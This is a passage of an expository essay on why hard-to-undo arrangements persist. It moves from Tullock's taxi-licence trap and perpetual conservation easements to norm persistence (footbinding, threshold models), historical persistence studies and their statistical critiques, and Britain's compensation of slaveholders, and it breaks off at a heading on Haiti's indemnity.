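Ending a property right takes something from the owner even when the change itself costs nothing, whereas hardly anybody would object to a better keyboard if everyone could switch for free. Owners rely on their titles when they build, borrow and hire, so they have a lot to defend. They also sell their titles, and the economist Gordon Tullock showed in *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975) why these sales make a bad grant so hard to reverse.

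One of Tullock's examples was the taxi licence. Suppose a town limits the number of taxis and gives the licences away. Each licence brings its holder 100 a year, forever, on top of what a driver would earn in an open market. At a discount rate of 5%, that income is worth 100/0.05 = 2,000 today.

1. The first holder pays nothing for the licence and sells it for 2,000, so he gains 2,000.
2. The buyer pays 2,000 and receives 100 a year. This is a return of 5%, the same as she could have earned elsewhere, so the licence has not made her any richer.
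3. If the town then abolishes the limit, the licence becomes worthless. The buyer loses 2,000, and the first holder keeps his money.

Suppose also that each licence costs passengers 130 a year. Of this, 100 goes to the holder in higher fares, and 30 is pure waste from trips that people no longer take. The cost to passengers is then worth 130/0.05 = 2,600 today. If passengers pay any compensation, the three parties end up as follows:

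| What the town does just after the sale | First holder | Buyer | Passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the licence | +2,000 | 0 | −2,600 |
| Abolishes it without compensation | +2,000 | −2,000 | 0 |
| Abolishes it and compensates the buyer | +2,000 | 0 | −2,000 |

The first holder does equally well in every row, because once he has sold, no change to the licence can recover what he gained. Compensated abolition is better than keeping the licence, but passengers save only the 600 of waste and still bear the 2,000. The table leaves out the cost of raising the compensation. If every 1 in tax causes another 0.30 of losses elsewhere in the economy, raising the 2,000 causes 600 of losses, which cancels the saving.

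The buyer also has a better moral claim than the first holder had. He would have been asking to keep a gift, but she paid full price for something the law allowed her to buy, perhaps with borrowed money. The same happens when somebody takes land by force and later owners buy it in good faith, which makes the original wrong harder to put right. The buyer will probably also fight harder than the passengers, since she stands to lose 2,000 at once and each of them loses a little on every ride.

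The loss depends on how permanent buyers expect the licence to be. Suppose they think that each year, after the holder has collected the 100, there is a 5% chance that the town will abolish the licence without compensation. They will then pay only 1,000 for it, half what they would pay if they expected it to be permanent. Abolition therefore costs a buyer half as much, and until then she earns 10% a year for bearing the risk. A credible promise of permanence doubles both the price and the loss if the town breaks the promise.

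Tullock concluded that governments should take more care not to create such privileges, since there may be no good way to end them. A farmer's title to her land differs from a taxi licence because much of her income comes from growing crops and not from keeping competitors out, so the town may have no good reason to end it. But when owners can sell a title, its price comes to reflect its value, so if the town later finds a reason to end it, the title will belong to someone who paid full price for it.

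### Binding successors by contract and deed

American legislatures cannot make ordinary laws unrepealable, but the law professor Christopher Serkin argues in *Public Entrenchment through Private Law* (2011) that local governments often get much the same result through private law. He treats entrenchment as a matter of degree, so any act is entrenching to the extent that it limits the choices of later governments. Planting a tree is slightly entrenching, because a later council might want a street lamp there. The ancient Locrians were near the other extreme. They required anyone proposing a change in the law to wear a noose, and hanged him if the vote went against him. They reportedly changed one law in two hundred years.

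A modern town government can bind its successors by signing a long contract with a private company, selling land or creating private rights over it, taking on debt that later taxpayers must repay, or letting somebody build on a site or destroy what is there. It may have good reasons to do so. For example, a developer might clean up a polluted site in return for a promise about future planning rules, but only if the promise will hold after the next election.

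Compensation rules determine how tightly these arrangements bind later governments. American courts have traditionally refused to enforce a government's promise not to regulate, but during the twentieth century they became willing to enforce a promise to pay compensation if it does. A later government can still legally change course, but it has to pay to do so.

Serkin argues that eminent domain, the power to take property for public use in return for compensation, also lets a government buy back control over choices that earlier governments made. Lawyers usually discuss the power as a way to assemble land for roads and other projects. Many states have restricted it in response to complaints that officials were abusing it, and Serkin thinks people debating those reforms have largely overlooked its use in regaining control over earlier choices.

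If a town can reverse a grant only by paying for it, the chance of reversal depends on the town's budget. Suppose it sells a field for 100,000 and later builds a road beside it, and after thirty years the field is worth 2 million. Compensation normally follows the current market value, so the town must pay 2 million to reverse the sale, including the value its own road added. A poor town could not afford this, even though it has the same legal power as a rich one.

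### Perpetual conservation easements

A conservation easement permanently restricts the use of land, usually by banning most development. A charity or public agency holds the right to enforce it, and it binds every later owner. Serkin's *Entrenching Environmentalism* (2010) describes how his home town of Marlboro, Vermont, planned to use one.

Marlboro had about 900 residents and a disused ski area, Hogback Mountain, with nearly 600 acres of woodland. When an owner seemed likely to develop it, local people organised a group to buy the land in 2008 and hold it until the town could raise the money to take it over. The town planned to give conservation easements over the land to the Vermont Land Trust, a charity, and to pay the charity to monitor them in perpetuity, although it could have just kept the land and left it alone.

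A later vote could have reversed an ordinary vote to protect the mountain. Under the easements, the town would own the land and the trust would hold the right to stop development, so neither could develop it alone. Serkin argues that this would bind more tightly than even selling the whole property to a conservation group, which might one day resell it. He calls the arrangement nearly the functional equivalent of a planning law that cannot be repealed.

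Serkin gives several reasons for worry. The voters might misjudge the future value of the land, or a well-organised minority might win a single vote and bind the town forever. Some of the cost would also fall on people with no say. Restricting development can raise the value of existing houses, which benefits current homeowners at the expense of renters and people who would like to move in later. Since the town would own the land, no developer would have a reason to argue for those people.

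There are also good reasons for the easements. Development is hard to reverse, so one council that favours growth could destroy what a dozen others had protected. Voters may not agree to pay for land that the next council could sell to a builder. Serkin adds that local voters may take future costs more seriously than national politicians do, because a bad commitment lowers the value of their own houses today.

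An easement combines a decision to leave the mountain undeveloped this year with a promise that nobody will ever build there. Arrow and Fisher's argument about option value supports the decision, because a later council can still allow building. It counts against the promise, which takes that choice away from later councils, unless the town has good reason to think they will choose badly.

Morriss (2023), in *Credible Commitments, Adaptability, & Conservation Easements*, explains that private donors in the United States can claim a federal tax deduction for a conservation easement only if it is perpetual, and that many land trusts refuse any other kind. Lawyers on Cape Cod therefore draft perpetual easements on land that some geologists say the sea will have washed away within 2,000 years. Many trusts accept only amendments that are neutral or make the restrictions stricter. But Morriss cites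 a study that found at least some holders willing to exchange or reduce their rights, so the restrictions are not always fixed in practice.

Morriss compares the conservation easement to the fee tail, an old form of English ownership under which land had to pass down a single family line, typically through male heirs. Courts and legislatures spent centuries dismantling it, and nearly every American state has abolished it or never recognised it. Ordinary easements can end in several ways, for example when one person comes to own both pieces of land. The trustees of a charitable trust can respond to new circumstances and ask a court for guidance. Morriss argues that conservation easements lack comparable ways to adapt, even though their drafters could not foresee the next few centuries.

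Serkin would keep the easements but, depending on the political conditions in which a town created them, let later governments buy them back for the original value of the development rights plus interest. Suppose Hogback's development rights were worth $800,000 at the start, Serkin's illustrative figure. At 3% interest, the town could recover them after thirty years for about $1.9 million, even if they would by then sell for $5 million. The town would have to want the change enough to pay for it, which would leave a good deal of protection in place, but the price of reversal would not rise with the land market.

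### Stable expectation as the point of property

David Hume and Jeremy Bentham thought that property is useful largely because property rights are hard to undo. Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that because possessions are scarce and easily taken, everyone gains from a convention that leaves each person in secure possession of what they have. He accepted that the convention has bad results in particular cases, as when a good man has to return a fortune to a miser. But if people could set the rules aside whenever somebody else would make better use of a thing, nobody could count on keeping anything.

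In *Principles of the Civil Code*, Bentham defined property as the expectation of benefiting from a thing. The law creates that expectation by protecting it. A farmer will not sow a field unless she expects to keep the harvest. An owner who loses a field suffers disappointment as well as lost income, and everyone who hears of it feels less secure. Bentham thought that a more equal distribution of wealth would make people happier, but that legislators should still put security first.

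This is a strong argument against seizing the taxi buyer's licence without compensation. It is a much weaker argument for issuing the licence, because nobody has an expectation to protect until the town does so. It also gives only limited support to perpetual rights, because Bentham wanted to protect the expectations of living people. He thought legislators could reconcile security with equality when an owner died, by limiting what distant relatives inherited without disappointing anyone who had counted on it.

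Another weakness of Hume's convention is that it protects whoever happens to be in possession when it begins. People who arrive later and find that others own everything may reasonably ask why they should accept the convention. Hume can answer that they benefit from stable property, and often they do. But they might have benefited more from an equally stable system that started from a different distribution.

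Anyone who claims a field claims that everyone else is obliged to keep off it. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant argued that one person's will cannot create such an obligation for others who are equally free, and that only a common lawful authority can. Since people need land and goods before such an authority exists, he allowed them to acquire things provisionally. They may defend what they hold, but they must be willing to join others under common laws, which can then settle who owns what. He thought acquisition stays provisional until such an order includes the whole human race.

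Owners under a working legal order have rights that others must respect, so calling property "provisional", as Kant does, doesn't mean that anyone may take the field back whenever they like. His argument is strongest where people stake claims before any shared authority exists, as they might in space. Its implications are less clear when a council grants away a field, because the council is a lawful authority for its current residents but may not be one for their great-grandchildren.

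Kant denied that churches or orders of knights could own land in perpetuity for the exclusive use of their successors. He argued that the state could end such arrangements at any time, provided that it compensated the living people who depended on them. Kant and Bentham disagreed about the foundations of property, but here they come close to agreeing in practice that the state owes a good deal to people who have relied on a right, and has much less obligation to preserve the right forever.

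### Where the burden falls

Both the first grant of property and its permanence need to be justified, and a good case for one is not enough to justify the other.

The case for the grant has to explain why this person should receive the gain. The council needs to settle this before it acts, because only then can it refuse without taking anything from anyone. In the taxi example, it could have auctioned the licences and kept the 2,000, or issued no licences at all, but it can do neither once the first holder has sold.

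Anyone who defends a permanent property right has to explain why later people should be unable to take it back, or should have to pay its full market price to do so. The usual argument, that owners need security, supports a secure title but not necessarily a permanent one. At a discount rate of 5%, a perpetual income of 100 a year is worth 2,000, and the first fifty years account for 1,826 of that. A buyer would therefore pay about 9% less for a right that ended after fifty years, and later residents would get it back.

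This comparison depends on the discount rate. At 2%, the first fifty years make up only about 63% of the value, so permanence matters much more to the owner. Someone planting slow-growing trees might also need more than fifty years, and any owner has less reason to look after land as the end of a term approaches. These could all be good reasons for a long or even permanent title in a particular case, but whoever asks for permanence should have to show that they apply.

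Once people have bought and sold the right, anyone who wants to abolish it without compensation must also justify doing so, because the loss would fall on a buyer who gained nothing from the original grant. In the taxi example, the passengers must therefore either keep the licence and lose 2,600 or buy it out and lose 2,000.

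## Why do norms outlast the belief in them?

Some norms last even after many of the people who follow them have stopped believing in them, and even though hardly anyone would lose if they ended. A taxi licence, by contrast, is hard to abolish partly because its holder would lose what she paid for it. In 1980, Raqiya Abdalla surveyed 70 women and 40 men at university in Somalia about female genital cutting. Among the women, 60% supported abolition, but 66% still planned to have their own daughters cut. Among the men, the figures were 58% and 50%. "No one dares to be the first to abandon it," she wrote. The political scientist Gerry Mackie quotes her survey as a sign that people can be trapped in a practice they would vote to end. His paper *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) explains how such a trap works and how people in China got out of one.

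### A custom that no family could leave alone

Chinese mothers began binding a daughter's feet when she was about six to eight. They bent the four smaller toes under the sole and kept the foot tightly bandaged day and night, to produce a foot about four inches long. The first six to ten years were extremely painful, and perhaps one girl in ten died. The custom probably began at the imperial court about a thousand years ago. Mackie thinks it was first used to stop the emperor's many consorts from escaping or taking lovers, and that families hoping to marry their daughters upward then copied it, rank by rank.

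Ordinary husbands had no harem to guard, but once footbinding was the norm, a girl with natural feet could not expect a respectable marriage. A missionary reported in 1865 that some Chinese thought footbinding useless but did it anyway so that their daughters could marry respectably. The Manchu emperors had banned it in 1665, with severe penalties, but the ban failed entirely.

Mackie treats footbinding as a convention in the economist Thomas Schelling's sense, a pattern that each person follows because they expect the others to follow it. He diagrams the families' situation, which invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose 101 families marry among themselves and, for each family, *n* is the number of others that have given up binding. Natural feet are worth *n* − 30 to a family, because a daughter has more possible husbands as *n* rises. Binding is worth *n*/4, because bound feet give a girl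 more of an advantage when fewer girls have them.

| Other families that have stopped (*n*) | Value of natural feet | Value of binding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 70 | 25 |

Every family would gain 70 if they all stopped the practice, but a family that stops alone loses 30. So they all continue, no matter how many privately dislike it.

A group of families can stop together even when no single family can stop alone. If 31 families stop, each has 30 others to marry among and does no worse than before, and members of a larger group do better. Once more than 40 have stopped, the remaining families also do better by stopping, so they stop too.

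Missionaries founded the first society against footbinding in 1874, borrowing the idea of a pledge from American campaigners who promised to give up alcohol. Members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons mattered as much as the one about daughters, because it guaranteed that the girls would have husbands.

Until the market tips, members of a pledge would gain more by breaking it than by keeping it, so the pledge depends on the dishonour of breaking a public promise. In the example, a member with 35 partners in the pledge gets a payoff of 5 from keeping it and would get 8.75 from breaking it. Mackie writes that the temptation to renege disappears once the group is large enough to benefit its members, but on his own diagram it lasts until the market tips.

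The reformers also told people that no other country bound women's feet, and explained the harm binding did. Suppose this information makes natural feet worth 10 more to everyone and binding worth 5 less. The tipping point then falls from 40 families to 20, so the 31 who have already pledged can tip the market without recruiting anyone. Mackie concludes that a campaign may change attitudes for years with no visible effect on behaviour until the convention shifts. He therefore advises reformers to measure progress by what people think.

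Chinese reformers set up their own society in 1897, and it eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share of females with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. (These figures must describe successive groups of girls, because older women's feet could not recover.)

The anthropologist Hill Gates doubts that the anti-footbinding societies did much to end the practice. Almost none of the people she surveyed remembered hearing any propaganda against it. She found that footbinding had been most common where women did work they could do with bound feet, such as making cloth at home, and she argues that it declined when factory goods undercut that work. Mackie replies that the two explanations are compatible, and that rural families may have felt the societies' influence indirectly. The speed of the change fits a convention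 better than it fits gradual modernisation. Parents still arranged nearly a third of urban marriages in the late 1940s, long after footbinding had disappeared from the cities. But we cannot tell from the speed what started the change, because cheap factory cloth could have pushed families past a tipping point just as a pledge could.

Mackie predicted that pledges would also help to end genital cutting in Africa. In a later chapter, he reported that villagers in Senegal had reinvented the pledge without knowing of his article, that it had succeeded in the village of Malicounda, and that neighbouring villages were devising their own. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from only a few villages.

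### Punishment can hold almost anything in place

A family that stopped foot-binding lost its marriage prospects even if nobody set out to punish it. People would happily stop following other norms if their neighbours let them. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, examined how punishment sustains such norms.

Suppose a village expects each household to hold an expensive feast. Holding the feast leaves a household 5 units worse off, but refusing leaves it 20 units worse off because the neighbours shun it, so every household holds the feast. It is less clear why the neighbours shun anyone. If shunning leaves each of them 1 unit worse off, a neighbour does better by leaving it to the rest. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe this as a problem that punishment creates when it solves the problem of getting people to comply,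 because people who comply but never punish can benefit from the efforts of those who do.

In Boyd and Richerson's model, the problem goes away if people also punish those who fail to punish. A neighbour then gives up 1 to avoid losing 20, whether or not the feast does anyone any good. The village could require a silly hat or a cruel initiation, provided that people lost less by complying than by being punished. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* gives food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting as examples of what punishment within a group can stabilise.

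Such a norm also takes little effort to maintain, because punishers have little to do once violators are rare. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) rely on this fact in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*. A visitor to the village might see feasts every week but never a punishment, and could easily conclude that everyone likes feasts.

The result shows that a norm's survival is not evidence that it is good, but it doesn't show that harmful norms are as common as helpful ones. *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* makes that stronger claim based on a model in which norms spread because they require individual sacrifice, whether or not the group benefits. But competition between groups can favour norms that help the group, and real punishers may care which norms they enforce. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* reports that people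 in economic games mainly punish those who let their partners down, not those who differ from everyone else. A useless feast would then be harder to sustain than a duty to help with the harvest, unless the villagers had come to see refusing the feast as letting the village down.

### One person's threshold

The families in the footbinding example all had the same preferences, but real people differ in how many others must act before they will. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that these differences can matter more than what people want on average. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before she does, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. This brings in the person with threshold 1,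 the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody has a threshold of 1, so nobody joins in. Newspapers would report a radical mob in the original crowd and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the new one, though 99 of the 100 people have the same thresholds in both.

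More realistic crowds can behave the same way. Granovetter also supposed that thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. About six people end up rioting when the spread is narrow, but when the standard deviation passes about 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100, even though the average threshold stays the same.

Thresholds can describe leaving a norm as well as joining a riot, and they show how a norm can be both durable and fragile. Suppose each of 100 villagers would drop a custom once enough others had. One would drop it unprompted, two would drop it after two others had, and the rest would need three others, four others, and so on up to 99. The first villager drops the custom and everyone else keeps it, perhaps for centuries. Then one of the two villagers who needed two others becomes slightly bolder and needs only one. That villager drops the custom, which prompts the next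 to do the same, and within weeks nobody follows it.

The one-person riot is the more robust of the two outcomes. Granovetter ran simulations in which people gave more weight to what their friends did. In the crowd where one person had rioted, the number rarely rose above five or ten, while in the crowd where all 100 had rioted, the riot usually stopped at one person. He also calculated that if crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, nobody or only one person riots in 51% of cases. A chain reaction that depends on each person triggering the next is easily interrupted, so a norm that one change could bring down may still last a long time.

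This makes it very hard to estimate *r*, the chance that later people will undo a bad arrangement. A council would need to know how thresholds are distributed among people who may not know their own. It could infer little from a long period of calm or a failed attempt at reform.

### Mistaken beliefs about other people

Thresholds depend on what people think others are doing or would approve of, and people can be wrong about this. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott tested the effect of correcting such a mistake. They recruited 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where custom gave a husband the final say over whether his wife took a job. The men attended sessions of about 30, mostly with others from their own neighbourhood. Each man privately said whether he agreed that women should be allowed to work outside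 the home, then guessed how many of the others in the room had agreed.

In private, 87% of the men agreed. On average, they guessed that about 63% of the others agreed. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man then chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Of the men who had heard the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of those who had not. Three to five months later, 16% of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group. About 6% had gone to an interview, compared with about 1% in the other group. The difference in employment was small and could have been due to chance.

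Some of these men acted after learning only that their neighbours already agreed with them, without anyone arguing with them about women's rights. But most of the informed men still took the gift card, so fear of disapproval was not the only thing keeping their wives at home. The method also depends on private support. If true support had been 30%, publishing that figure could have strengthened the norm.

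In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues tested whether a determined minority can change a group's convention. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, paired members saw a picture of a face and each proposed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they did not. Nobody could see the whole group, but each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates, making up 15% to 35% of each group, who always proposed the same alternative name.

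Minorities smaller than about 25% of the group failed, while those that reached that size generally won over most of the group. In one case, one more person turned failure into success, much as in Granovetter's square.

The 25% tipping point may not apply to other norms. Participants had no attachment to the name they were using, whereas a family that gave up footbinding risked a daughter's future. In the researchers' model, the tipping point also changed with how many past rounds people remember. More generally, the new name did not have to be better than the old one. The result gives reformers hope, but a committed minority could overturn a decent norm in the same way, including one that reformers had established.

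### A hatred passed down for six centuries

In the cases so far, people kept up a practice that many of them doubted. A belief can also long outlast the circumstances it arose in. During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in many German towns accused Jews of poisoning the wells and murdered them, while other towns with Jewish residents had no such attacks. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), the economic historians Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth compared the two sets of towns as they were nearly 600 years later.

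In the 1920s, attacks on Jews were about six times more likely in German towns that had murdered their Jews during the plague. The Nazi Party's share of the vote there in 1928 was about one and a half times as high. These towns also deported more of their Jewish residents after 1933 and sent more antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer*. Many German towns had expelled their Jews by the sixteenth century and had none for hundreds of years, so people there must often have passed on the hatred without knowing any Jews.

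Pogroms in the 1920s were rare even in the towns with a violent past, so "six times more likely" refers to a small number of events. Critics also argue that the statistical tests usually used in this kind of research overstate links with the distant past. The evidence is stronger because votes, letters, deportations and attacks all show the same pattern. If the link is real, it was not inevitable, because Voigtländer and Voth found it weaker or absent in towns with a lot of long-distance trade or immigration. That fits Mackie's view that people need to see an alternative before they can leave a convention, though traders may also have had a financial reason to tolerate outsiders.

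### Did slavery end because people saw that it was wrong?

Families could all gain by giving up footbinding together, but slaveholders would have lost money by giving up slavery even if they had all pledged to do so. Abolition is therefore a harder test of whether societies correct their moral mistakes, and historians disagree about why it happened.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery was contingent, meaning that history could easily have gone otherwise. Enslaved people had resisted in many slave societies, so he asks why only Britain in the early 1800s had a successful abolition campaign. Following the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, he finds it surprising that people who benefited from slavery attacked it. He gives much of the credit to a small group of Quakers, above all Benjamin Lay, a widely mocked eighteenth-century activist.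 In her review of the book, also titled *What We Owe The Future*, Piper summarises him as concluding that slavery could have lasted until today without an organised movement against it. She adds that someone else might have ended it later, perhaps after decades or even centuries.

The best-known rival explanation is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery as it became less profitable. Logos' *What We Owe the Past* objects that MacAskill dismisses this view too quickly and cites the historian Robin Blackburn against it, even though Blackburn calls his own findings consistent with a strong version of it. But Seymour Drescher showed in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain's slave colonies were still growing when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, which counts heavily against the idea that slavery was declining anyway.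 Other economic causes are still possible. The growth of manufacturing, for example, could have weakened the planters' influence in Parliament while their estates still made money.

Schliesser (2022) complains in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* that MacAskill leaves out politics and violence. MacAskill's book barely discusses the revolution in Haiti, where enslaved people rose in 1791 and founded an independent state in 1804, and Schliesser does not recall any mention of the American Civil War. MacAskill acknowledges that a full history would cover the resistance of enslaved people, but he sets it aside because it was common to many slave societies and so cannot explain why abolition came when it did. This reasoning works for resistance in general but not for Haiti, because a revolt that defeated the slaveholders and kept power was very unusual, and it happened just before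 Britain banned the slave trade. Persuasion was not enough for the slaveholders in Britain's colonies either, since Parliament paid them compensation.

Schliesser also thinks that MacAskill makes opposition to slavery look newer and more Quaker than it was. Lay admired an earlier writer, Thomas Tryon, and Adam Smith probably influenced the parliamentary campaigner William Wilberforce. If many people were reaching similar conclusions, abolition depended less on Lay, though it could still have depended on somebody turning those conclusions into a campaign.

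The evidence that slavery could have ended at a different time or in a different way is stronger than the evidence that it might never have ended. Historians have only one course of events to study, so they can't observe what would have happened without the Quakers. But none of the rival accounts describes a moral error that corrected itself. If MacAskill is right, campaigners had to organise against the interests of powerful people. If Williams is right, slavery ended when it stopped being profitable, and his account gives no reason to expect that wrongs will end while they remain profitable. If Schliesser is right about revolt and war, some enslaved people had to fight for their freedom.

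Enslaved people knew slavery was wrong without decades of moral argument, but they lacked the power to end it, and most of the people who had that power had reasons not to listen. An error can therefore persist after it has been discovered, which is part of the case for requiring stronger justification for choices that are hard to undo. Britain banned the slave trade and used its navy against it, but slavery remained legal in Brazil until 1888, and several more generations lived and died under it.

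## Do old wrongs persist, and can they still be put right?

After an unjust rule is repealed, the people it harmed may stay poor, and so may their children. In the example of the council and its bad rule, repeal returned the loss to zero, but it achieves less if harm outlasts the institution that caused it. For two decades, economists have studied how long such harm lasts. Cioni, Federico and Vasta (2022), in *Persistence studies*, counted 75 articles in ten leading economics journals since 2001 that look for the historical roots of present conditions.

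### Forced labour in Peru

From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish government in Peru and Bolivia ran a forced-labour draft called the mita. More than 200 indigenous communities each had to send a seventh of their adult men to the silver mines of Potosí or the mercury mines of Huancavelica. Communities outside the mita's boundary owed nothing. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, Dell (2010) used that boundary to test whether the draft still affects people's lives.

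The Spanish chose communities that were high in the mountains and close to the mines, and these might have been poorer even without the mita, so simply comparing them with other communities would mislead. Dell therefore studied a stretch of the boundary in southern Peru where the land is equally high on both sides and people are about equally likely to speak an indigenous language. Spanish tax assessments from 1572, just before the draft began, were also about the same on both sides. Her regressions let living standards vary smoothly from place to place, so only a jump at the boundary would count as an effect of the mita.

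Melissa Dell found that the mita, a system of forced mine labor in colonial Peru, had lasting effects. In 2001, nearly 190 years after the mita ended, households in the old mita districts consumed about 25% less than households outside them. In 2005, their children were about 6 percentage points more likely to be stunted.

Dell's explanation is mostly about land. To keep workers available for the mines, the colonial government restricted haciendas (large estates with their own labour force) in mita districts and left the land in communal ownership. Soon after the mita ended, the Peruvian government abolished communal ownership but gave the peasants no enforceable titles. Outsiders confiscated much of their land, and rebellions and banditry followed. Hacienda owners outside the boundary had secure titles and enough political influence to get roads built, and small farmers there still use those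 roads to reach markets. If Dell is right, abolishing the draft could not have repaired the damage, because much of it came from the land arrangements that had developed around it.

### The slave trades and trust

The slave trades may still affect how much people in Africa trust one another. As the trades went on, Africans could partly protect themselves by selling others. In the 1840s, the missionary Sigismund Koelle asked 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone how they had lost their freedom, and almost 20% said relatives or friends had sold them. *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nunn and Wantchekon, 2011) suggests that distrust benefited people in such places and that parents passed it on to their children.

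One study combined estimates of how many people the Atlantic and Indian Ocean slave trades took from each ethnic group with a 2005 survey of 17 African countries. The survey asked people how much they trusted their relatives, neighbours and local council. Members of groups that had lost more people trusted others less. A rise of one standard deviation in slave exports was associated with a fall of 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations in trust.

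Groups that were already less trusting may have sold more slaves. To account for this, Nunn and Wantchekon used a group's distance from the coast, which affected how many people the traders took but should have had no other effect on trust. The results were similar, and distance from the coast did not predict trust in Europe or Asia. They also found that people's ancestry mattered at least twice as much as where they lived now, which suggests that people carried the distrust with them when they moved.

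Nunn and Wantchekon find that slave exports account for only about 1% of the variation in how much people trust their neighbours, so the effect on any one person is small. They also say the effect may be temporary, since the slave trades lasted over 400 years and had ended only about a century before the survey.

### When neighbouring places look alike

Both studies compare places, and places near each other tend to be similar for many reasons. In *Understanding Persistence*, the economist Morgan Kelly applied basic checks for geographical trends to 25 studies from leading journals and found that the estimated effects typically fell by over half. He then developed the criticism with Timothy Conley.

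In simulations for *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) scattered 250 imaginary towns over a map and gave each town a historical score and a modern score. The two scores were unrelated, but each varied gradually across the map, as rainfall does. A standard test treats these towns as 250 separate pieces of evidence, although for estimating an average they carried only about as much information as 12 unrelated towns. The test should mistakenly report a link about 5% of the time, but it did so in 38% of the simulations, and in 8% the evidence for the false link looked overwhelming.

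Conley and Kelly then retested one leading result from each of 30 studies. They added controls for broad geographical patterns and grouped places into a few large regions, so that neighbouring places no longer counted as independent evidence. Only two of the 30 results stayed significant at the usual 5% level. The table gives p-values, the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect.

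| Study | Original p-value | Conley and Kelly's p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Dell on the mita | 0.001 | 0.19 |
| Nunn and Wantchekon on trust | below 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Voigtländer and Voth on pogroms in Germany | 0.012 | 0.07 |

This test is strict. With four regions, a result that would ordinarily just pass at the 5% level gets a p-value of 0.14, so a real effect can easily fail it. Conley and Kelly warn that failing the test doesn't show that an effect is absent, because the data may be too weak to tell.

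The result on trust looks the weaker of the first two. Once Conley and Kelly control for location, it is indistinguishable from zero even by the ordinary test. Dell's result suffers more from imprecision. In her own most flexible model, consumption was about 28% lower in mita districts within 50 kilometres of the boundary, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no effect. Conley and Kelly also seem to have retested only her consumption result, since their sample is almost exactly the size of her household survey. Her finding on stunting uses the heights of over 100,000 children and is more precise, though it also weakens in the most flexible model.

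Hans-Joachim Voth, who co-wrote the study of German pogroms, replied to earlier versions of the criticism. Voth (2020), in *Persistence*, accepts that researchers often credit the wrong cause or search through their data until something looks significant, but he questions the critiques' validity and concludes that persistence is real. The two sides have since moved closer on method. Becker, Boll and Voth (2026), in *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*, provide software to detect and correct an extreme form of the problem, in which values drift so persistently across a map that unrelated variables appear to be linked. The two sides have not yet settled how many of the published findings are false.

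Publication habits probably exaggerate the findings further. *Persistence a critical review* (2023) warns about studies with too little data and about researchers who test many hypotheses and report only the ones that worked. Papers that find no lasting effect from a past wrong also seem unlikely to become famous.

The evidence does not support a general rule that old wrongs last for centuries, and any single figure should be treated with caution. But the argument that hard-to-undo choices need stronger justification depends only on the claim that ending an institution does not by itself give people back what they lost. For some wrongs, governments kept accounts that show this without regression analysis.

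### Paying the slaveholders

Britain's Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 ended slavery for about 800,000 people, most of them in the Caribbean. It also set aside £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, to compensate slaveholders, but nothing for the people they had enslaved. Freed people over six had to keep working for the same masters as "apprentices" until the scheme collapsed in 1838. They were unpaid for most of the week, so their labour covered part of the cost of their own emancipation.

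Property law had given slave owners a claim against anyone who wanted to end slavery. Owners had bought, inherited and mortgaged people for generations. Like the buyer of Tullock's taxi licence, a recent owner could protest that she had paid full price. Some claimants were widows in Britain who lived on annuities secured on Caribbean estates. But the taxi example involves only buyers, sellers and passengers, while slavery also involved the people who were owned. A debate about how to treat the buyer fairly leaves out these enslaved people, who had by far the strongest claim.

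There was a serious argument for compensating slaveholders. They and their creditors had many friends in Parliament, and without the money they might have delayed abolition for years. Someone enslaved in Jamaica in 1833 could reasonably have preferred freedom with a payment to her owner to remaining enslaved. That was a reason to pay slaveholders in order to get the law passed, but it does not explain why the people they had enslaved received nothing.

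The government borrowed £15 million of the money in 1835 through a syndicate led by the bankers Nathan Rothschild and Moses Montefiore, and gave claimants the rest in government stock. The Treasury later rolled the loan into other debt, which it redeemed on 1 February 2015. By then nobody could have identified a separate slavery loan. Until that date, British taxpayers, including some descendants of people the Act had freed, were servicing debt that included it.

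Commissioners handled some 46,000 claims. They used sale prices in each colony from 1822 to 1830 and sorted enslaved people into classes by the work they did. It was tedious, but they finished most of it within a few years. Nobody calculated the enslaved people's unpaid wages. Officials could evidently put a figure on a complicated historical loss when the claimants had records and political influence.

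### Haiti's indemnity

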